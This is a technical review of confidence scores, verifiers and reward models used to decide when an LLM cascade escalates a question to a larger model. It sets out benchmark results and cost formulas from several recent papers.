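*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether P(True) is worth a second call to the model. The tests used five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

Phalod computed the log-probability of each option's text, as both a sum and a mean over its tokens, instead of having the models write an answer. It then applied softmax across the options and used the highest probability as the confidence score. It computed P(True) for the option with the highest mean log-probability. The table shows AUROC.

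| Model | ARC: mean | ARC: sum | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: mean | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

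On ARC, P(True) was much better than the mean for three models and also beat the sum. On TruthfulQA, the sum beat P(True) for all five models, perhaps because a model that has learned a misconception will also label it true when asked. The wording of the request also mattered there. Asking the smaller Qwen model to audit the answer raised its AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

Even the ARC result is less decisive than it looks, because the sum and the mean sometimes chose different options. If Qwen 2.5 7B answered only the 80% of questions with the highest scores, 23.5% of its answers were wrong with the sum and 27.1% with P(True). If it answered only the top half, 14.8% were wrong with the sum and 12.1% with P(True). Which score works better therefore depends on how many answers the system needs to keep.

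Phalod's mean is also a weak baseline. It averages over the text of each option, and the study didn't test the usual multiple-choice score, which is the probability of the answer's letter.

### The way of measuring can change the winner

In Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers, whether the token score beat stated confidence on average depended on the prompt used to compute the token score. Its average AUROC was 0.757 under the prompt that had produced the answer and 0.568 after the bare question, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The better score changed between the two conditions in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only changes where the evidence was clear in both.

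Most of the change came from the instruction. When the prompt asked only for a short answer and didn't mention confidence, the token score was already ahead by 0.019 on average. A similar shift appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. When the models instead chose a lettered option, the method with the higher AUROC never changed.

Kim and Kang recommend measuring the token probabilities of a model's answer under the prompt that produced it. A cascade does this if it records the probabilities as the cheap model generates its answer. The low score after a bare question is mainly a reason for caution about published comparisons, some of which don't report the prompt they used.

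The better score can also change with the task. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability of the chosen option with stated confidence in seven models that answer questions about images. On MMBench, a general test, the option's probability had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, and stated confidence 0.46 to 0.78. On the much harder MMMU-Pro, stated confidence was better for at least four of the five open models. For InternVL2.5-4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 and the option's probability 0.32, so wrong answers usually had a higher probability than correct ones.

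### Asking several small models

A cascade can ask several small models once each, instead of sampling one model repeatedly, and pass the question to a larger model if their answers disagree. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) tested this for translation, summarization and question answering in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*.

Their cascade measures how similar each answer is to the others. Suppose answers A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.6. A's average similarity to the other two is 0.70, B's is 0.75 and C's is 0.55. The cascade picks B and keeps it if 0.75 is above the threshold. The method doesn't need token probabilities or training, so the small models can come from different companies.

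The large model was Llama 3.1 70B. The table compares the best cascade of each kind when it could use 40% of the large model's computation, including the computation used by all the small models.

| Task | Agreement | Token probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (answers from a passage), accuracy | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| News summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English, BLEURT (a learned quality score) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
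| TriviaQA, accuracy | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

Agreement did clearly better on SQuAD but only slightly better on summaries and translation. Some of its advantage comes from choosing the best of three answers, which a cascade with one small model can't do. Soiffer and colleagues also chose the combination of models that performed best on each task after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might gain less.

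Token probabilities were the best method on TriviaQA. Of the small models, only Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably good at these questions, so the others often disagreed with it because they were wrong. The answers were also only one to three tokens long, which suits token probabilities.

The agreement cascade was faster on the other three tasks. On SQuAD, it took 163 milliseconds per question to reach 98% of the large model's quality, compared with 221 for the token-probability cascade and 410 for the large model. These times assume that the small models run in parallel. If a single machine has to run them one after another, the extra models could cancel out the time saved.

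## How do token probabilities compare with trained verifier models?

A learned verifier is a model trained to predict whether an answer is correct. In principle, it can reject a wrong answer even when the first model gave every token in it a probability near 1, which a test based on token probabilities can't do. The amount of labeled data and computation a verifier needs depends on its design.

### Four kinds of verifier

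An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues trained an early one for grade-school maths in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A developer has a model write many solutions to questions with known answers, and a program labels each solution correct or incorrect by checking its final answer. The developer then fine-tunes a language model to predict the label. Labelling this way takes little work, but a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labelled correct.

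A process reward model scores every step of a solution. People can label the steps used to train it, but this is expensive. A program can instead estimate the labels by having a model continue the solution several times from each step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets 0.75. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another method, PRIME, which derives step scores from final-answer labels alone. As Kang and colleagues note, the lowest step score is usually used as the score for the whole solution, which emphasizes mistakes.

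A generative verifier writes an analysis of the answer before giving its verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 written verifications. A developer can also prompt a strong model to check the answer without further training. Either way, the verifier may write as much text as the model it checks.

The fourth kind is a probe, or head, trained on the internal state of the model that wrote the answer. That model has already processed the text, so the probe adds very little computation, but it works only with that model.

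| Method | Labels needed for training | Extra parameters | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | right or wrong for each solution | often as many as the answering model | one pass over the solution |
| Process reward model | usually a score for each step | often as many as the answering model | one pass over the solution |
| Generative verifier | written critiques, or none if only prompted | usually a whole model | writing a critique |
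| Head on the internal state | right or wrong for that model's solutions | often millions | almost none |
| Mean log-probability | none | none | almost none |

As a rough rule, the computation a language model needs is proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. One experiment in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) pairs a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Checking a solution there takes about 2.3 times as much computation as writing it. The paper also uses probes with 19 million parameters, and one of these would add only about 0.6% to the work of a 3-billion-parameter model. (The wait is shorter than the computation suggests, because a verifier can process all the tokens of a finished solution at once.)

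### A verifier that adds one token

*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepConf, which scores a solution from its token probabilities, with five existing reward models and the paper's new verifier.

Their verifier belongs to the fourth kind. As a language model writes, it caches intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. To check a solution, the program adds one special token, which the model processes using this cache. The program switches on small trained changes to the model's weights for that token only, and a small network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The changes are off while the model writes, so its answers stay the same.

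For training, Zhuang and colleagues had the model write eight solutions to each question and labelled them by their final answers. They also needed a target for unfinished solutions. If y is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the target after t of T tokens is

target = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t/T.

The target starts at 0.5, for complete uncertainty, and rises linearly to 1 for a correct solution or falls linearly to 0 for an incorrect one. This favours short solutions. After 300 tokens, the target is 0.75 for a correct 600-token solution but only 0.55 for a correct 3,000-token one.

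The main tests used three models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and two years of the AIME, with 128 solutions to each problem. In the voting test, each method discarded the lowest-scoring half of the solutions and weighted the remaining votes by score. In the picking test, each method returned the highest-scoring solution. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B.

| Score | Voting, AIME 2024 | Voting, AIME 2025 | Picking, AIME 2024 | Picking, AIME 2025 |
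|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority, or one random attempt) | 75.4% | 66.5% | 60.3% | 46.7% |
| DeepConf | 77.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% | 43.1% |
| VersaPRM-8B | 75.5% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 43.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 74.3% | 66.6% | 73.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 78.2% | 63.5% | 71.8% | 53.3% |
| One-token verifier | 83.3% | 69.3% | 73.4% | 53.9% |

In voting, DeepConf did as well as the existing reward models. Averaged over all three models and both years, its accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 53.8% for plain majority voting and 55.1% for the best of the five reward models. AceMath-RM-7B, the only outcome reward model among them, lowered accuracy to 50.5%. The one-token verifier reached 58.9%.

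The new verifier had an advantage over the other trained ones because it learned from solutions by the same model it was checking. Its lead is therefore better evidence for training a verifier on that model's solutions than for using internal states. Each AIME set also has only 30 problems. Zhuang and colleagues averaged 64 runs, but every run drew on the same pool of 256 solutions per problem, so the small spread between runs doesn't measure how much the results would change with new problems.

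The main comparison also leaves out a plain token count. This omission matters because the training target favours short solutions, and in Mallappa's tests, length alone ranked solutions better than any confidence score did.

The verifier also did better on easier problems. On GSM8K, with two older 7-billion-parameter models, DeepConf improved a vote over 64 solutions by 0.5 and 0.8 points, while a small version of the one-token verifier improved it by 3.4 and 3.7 points. The verifier's training data for this test came from only 10,000 examples.

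Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, also trained a verifier on one model's own solutions. Its score is a mean log-probability, but it comes from a second model that learned to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and the answer. At first this second model tended to ignore the answer, so Korman added a training term that encourages it to assign a higher log-probability to reasoning behind right answers than to reasoning behind wrong ones.

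Korman tested the inverse model with Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to reach a target. Choosing answers with the inverse model was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. Countdown doesn't need a trained verifier, because a few lines of code can check an answer exactly. Still, the gain shows how much training can improve a token-probability score.

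### Why voting hides a weak score

DeepConf did much worse at picking a single solution. On AIME 2025, the solution it picked for Qwen3-4B was right 43.1% of the time, less often than a random attempt. Across the two models tested this way, it averaged 50.2%, compared with 48.8% for a random attempt. This is roughly what you would expect if, as Zenn and Geiping found, probability and correctness are almost unrelated among answers to the same question.

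A weak score does less harm when it filters solutions before a vote than when it picks a single solution, because most of a vote's accuracy comes from counting answers, while a pick depends entirely on which solution scores highest. If the score is useless, discarding half the solutions leaves roughly the same mix of answers, so the most common one usually still wins.

Suppose half of 128 solutions are right, and the score has three levels.

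| Score | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0% | 2% |
| Medium | 80% | 30% |
| Low | 20% | 68% |

The AUROC is 0.73, which is fair. If the system keeps the 64 solutions with the highest scores, about 46 of them will be right, so a majority vote among them is safe. Picking the single highest-scoring solution is riskier. If each of 64 wrong solutions has a 2% chance of scoring high enough to be picked, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. With only four solutions, two of them wrong, that chance is 4%, so writing more solutions makes this method less reliable.

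The general formula follows from the setup in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). Let p be the chance that a solution is right, g(s) the density of right solutions at score s, and H(s) the share of all solutions that score below s. With n solutions and no ties,

P(the pick is right) = n × p × ∫ g(s) × H(s)ⁿ⁻¹ ds.

When n is large, H(s)ⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero except at the very highest scores. AUROC averages over all scores, so it can be high even if the few highest scores belong to wrong solutions.

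With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, the solutions that DeepConf picked averaged 9,664 tokens, compared with 5,447 for the one-token verifier's picks. DeepConf may have gone wrong here by favouring solutions that had begun to repeat themselves, since repeated text is easy to predict. Kang and colleagues found this problem with perplexity, which gave high confidence to responses that never reached an answer, often because they were repeating themselves.

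By contrast, Math-Shepherd lowered Qwen3-4B's voting accuracy on AIME 2024 but was the best method for picking in both years. Its 66.5% on AIME 2025 is 12.6 points above the next best result, which is hard to explain. It came only fourth on the same problems with the 32-billion-parameter model, so a few of the 30 problems may account for much of its lead.

No method of picking one answer beat a plain majority vote on average. Over two models and two years, the best verifier reached 61.2% and the vote reached 62.6%. Counting matching answers is therefore better when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Picking is mainly useful for outputs such as programs and essays, which rarely match exactly.

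The results on picking among attempts at the same question probably understate how useful token probabilities are for escalation, because a cascade has to rank answers to different questions.

A verifier can also save computation by discarding solutions early. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the system dropped the lower-scoring half of the unfinished solutions every 300 tokens until one remained. If full solutions run to 6,000 tokens, starting from 128 of them takes about 80,000 tokens this way, compared with 768,000 to finish them all. With Qwen3-4B, the one-token verifier was right 67.0% of the time on AIME 2024 and 49.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 62.0% and 43.5% for DeepConf. Both were far less accurate than a vote over complete solutions.

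### Self-certainty and reward models

Kang and colleagues used self-certainty, the distance of the token distribution from a uniform one, to choose among answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They also ranked the answers by self-certainty and weighted their votes by rank. With N answers, the one ranked r gets (N − r + 1)ᵖ votes, so p = 0 gives a plain majority vote and a very large p selects the most confident answer. With eight answers and p = 0.3, the top answer gets 1.87 votes and the bottom one gets 1.

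The comparison also included a 3-billion-parameter outcome reward model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for maths. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on CRUXEval-O, where the model must predict the output of a short Python program.

| Method | GSM8K, 8 answers | GSM8K, 64 answers | CRUXEval-O, 8 answers | CRUXEval-O, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 82.1% | 82.1% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
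| Pick by perplexity | 87.0% | 87.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Pick by self-certainty | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Pick by outcome reward model | 88.6% | 89.9% | 42.0% | 39.6% |
| Pick by process reward model | 93.5% | 95.2% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 91.0% | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty (p = 1.2) | 89.5% | 91.0% | 47.9% | 50.9% |

On grade-school maths, the process reward model was clearly the best method, 4.2 points ahead of a majority vote with 64 answers. Self-certainty, which needs no training, scored slightly below the outcome reward model. On the Python task, the process reward model did better than either token-probability score but worse than a plain majority vote. The outcome reward model did worse than taking the first usable answer, and it did worse with 64 answers than with eight.

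Self-certainty beat perplexity in every column, and on GSM8K its lead grew with the number of answers. But the weighted vote gained at most half a point over a plain vote. Kang and colleagues also tried choosing the answer whose samples had the highest *average* self-certainty. On competition maths with 64 samples, this cut accuracy from 63.4% to 32.9%, presumably because a wrong answer from one sample with very high self-certainty could beat a right answer from 40 samples.

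### Verifiers outside their training data

A verifier learns to recognize the kinds of mistakes in its training data, and other tasks or models may produce different kinds. The Python results are a mild example of this common problem.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) measures how much worse verifiers that check translations into formal logic perform on six datasets in unfamiliar styles than on data like their training data. The table shows AUROC.

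| Verifier | Familiar data | Average of six unfamiliar datasets | Worst of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 0.762 | 0.541 | 0.509 |
| Process reward model | 0.756 | 0.687 | 0.559 |
| Generative verifier | 0.956 | 0.745 | 0.593 |
| Improved generative verifier | 0.961 | 0.853 | 0.642 |

The outcome reward model was little better than guessing on unfamiliar data. The generative verifiers' performance fell less, though the improved one was the paper's own design and still did poorly on the hardest dataset. The drop from 0.762 to 0.541 is similar to the one Nguyen's router showed when the questions changed, while log-probability showed no similar drop.

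Verifiers trained on other kinds of problems can also transfer poorly to maths. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a process reward model on artificial logic problems, where a program can label every step. When tested on finding errors in written maths solutions, the model had an F1 score of 4.1 before this training and only 19.2 after training on 20,000 examples.

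Finding the first bad step is also hard for large general models. On 100 artificial solutions of 7 to 10 steps, GPT-5 scored 0.866 for judging individual steps but only 0.575 for finding the first error. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.632 and 0.103. A process reward model that judges most steps correctly can therefore still misjudge the whole solution, especially if the solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step.

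### Spending the same computation on voting

Evaluations should compare a verifier with other uses of the same amount of computation, such as generating more answers and voting. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The paper's system rewrites a solution as a chain of small steps, prompts language models to judge each one, and returns an answer only if every step passes.

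The main version used two open models of 14 and 20 billion parameters. It answered 35% of the time and was right in 87.6% of those cases, while the first attempts it started from were right 56.3% of the time. But it generated 44,761 tokens per question, the equivalent of 8.5 ordinary attempts. Voting over eight attempts, and answering only when enough of them agreed, also produced answers to 35 of the 100 questions, of which 29 (82.9%) were right. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so we can't tell from this experiment which method is better.

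Many refusals also had nothing to do with the quality of the answer. In a separate run with a different version of the system, 52 of 88 completed questions failed because the system couldn't put the solution into the required form, so they never reached a judge. A cascade that escalated every refusal would also run the larger model on these formatting failures.

More attempts also can't make up for a verifier that accepts too many wrong answers. Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. It then accepts an attempt with probability a = pt + (1 − p)f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* splits the chance of success after n attempts into two factors, the chance that the verifier accepts anything and the chance that an accepted answer is right:

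P(success) = (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) × pt/a.

With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, eight attempts give a 63% chance of success, and more attempts can't raise it above 69%. For a harder question with p = 0.05, that limit falls to 32%.

Running the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict may not help. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 68% of the time. Repetition helps only with wrong answers that the verifier accepts less than half the time.

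Costs also vary a lot between designs. *VeriHarness* (2026) compares ways of checking long tasks by AI agents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, its own method of choosing among attempts cost $1.44 per task, a tenth as much as a rival method, and improved results twice as much. With Claude Opus 4.8, it cost $3.92, about half the estimated cost of majority voting, because voting needed prompts containing ten long attempts. The method could still miss mistakes that every attempt shared, because the model assigned to challenge the consensus sometimes upheld them.

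### When a verifier repays its cost

The earlier formula for a cascade's cost, 1 + rg, shows how good a verifier has to be. If checking every answer costs v and changes the share of questions escalated from r to r′, the cost becomes 1 + v + r′g. At equal accuracy, the verifier saves money if

r − r′ > v/g.

A verifier about the size of the small model has a v of roughly 1. To be worth using, it must cut escalation by more than 8.3 percentage points if g is 12, for example from 40% to below 31.7%. If g is only 3, the cut must be more than 33 points, which the verifier has almost no chance of achieving. A probe with a v of 0.006 is worth using for almost any reduction in escalation, although these figures leave out labeling and training.

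If the cascade runs the verifier only on the half of answers with the lowest token probabilities, the required cut falls to 4.2 points when g is 12.

The closest test of this idea uses disagreement between samples instead of token probabilities. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small open models answer each question four times. If all four answers agreed, the system returned that answer. Otherwise, it made one call to a stronger model to check the competing solutions, without showing how many votes each had.

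| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gain over a majority vote | 6 points | 12 points | 18 points |
| Gain with the stronger checker | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Gain when the small model checked itself | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra computation, as a share of the four attempts | 44% | 83% | 100% |

The test included altered versions of the problems, chosen partly because the checker had answered them correctly. On the original problems alone, the gains were 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. Letting the checker reason freely, rather than fill in a structured list of conditions, added another 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points on the full set.

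Agrawal and colleagues derive a rule for when a checker's verdict should overturn a vote. Suppose answers with three votes are right 75% of the time and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time. Their odds of being right are 3 to 1 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of 12, so the checker must be more than 12 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. A checker that approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a ratio of only 3. If it approved only 5% of wrong answers, the ratio would be 18. The small models failed this test because they approved their own solutions far too often.

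The agreement check mainly saves computation. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested Qwen on hard science problems with a rule that stopped sampling when the first eight answers mostly agreed. The rule used an average of 40 samples per question instead of 64, and accuracy was 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always drawing 64. The accuracy gain in Agrawal and colleagues' system therefore has to come from the checker.

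A checker stronger than the first model could probably answer many of the questions itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, warns that a verifier may beat a vote because it solves the question better, not because it is good at judging answers. A cascade might therefore do better to skip the check and send the question straight to the stronger model. Checking makes sense if it takes much less compute than a fresh answer, or if seeing the candidate answers helps the checker. In the video study, the weakest of five verifiers gained most from seeing the candidates, but weak verifiers also tended to favour answers in a particular position.

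### Replacing the verifier with token probabilities

*From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) tested token probabilities and a process reward model as ways to decide when to call a larger model. A small model writes each step of a maths solution, and the larger one rewrites any step that scores too low. The paper's main score gives 30% of the weight to the lowest token log-probability in the step and 70% to a measure, based on the model's attention weights, of how strongly the step's tokens draw on the question and earlier steps.

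The table shows average accuracy over four maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| How the system checks each step | Versions of each step | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No check, larger model writes everything | 1 | 71.3% |
| Process reward model | 1 | 71.2% |
| Token log-probability only | 16 | 71.2% |
| Log-probability and attention | 1 | 72.2% |
| Log-probability and attention | 16 | 73.0% |

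Log-probability alone matched the process reward model, but it had 16 versions of each step to choose from. With one version each, the combined score beat the reward model by 1.0 point here and by 1.4 points on average across three pairs of models. With 16 versions, the combined score took 34 minutes on GSM8K, compared with more than 41 for the reward model. The attention measure works only with open-weight models.

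These results favour trying token probabilities first, since they need no extra computation. But a cascade that verifies only doubtful answers never checks those with high token probabilities, including the well-learned mistakes that a verifier would be most useful for catching. Selecting answers for verification when samples disagree also misses these mistakes if all the samples repeat the same error.

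A developer could run a small classifier head on every answer and use a larger verifier only when the head and the token probabilities disagree. Training the head would require labelled answers from the model in use, which should include confident mistakes. Without such labels, the developer could send a small random sample of confident answers to the larger verifier to estimate how many errors the token-probability check misses.
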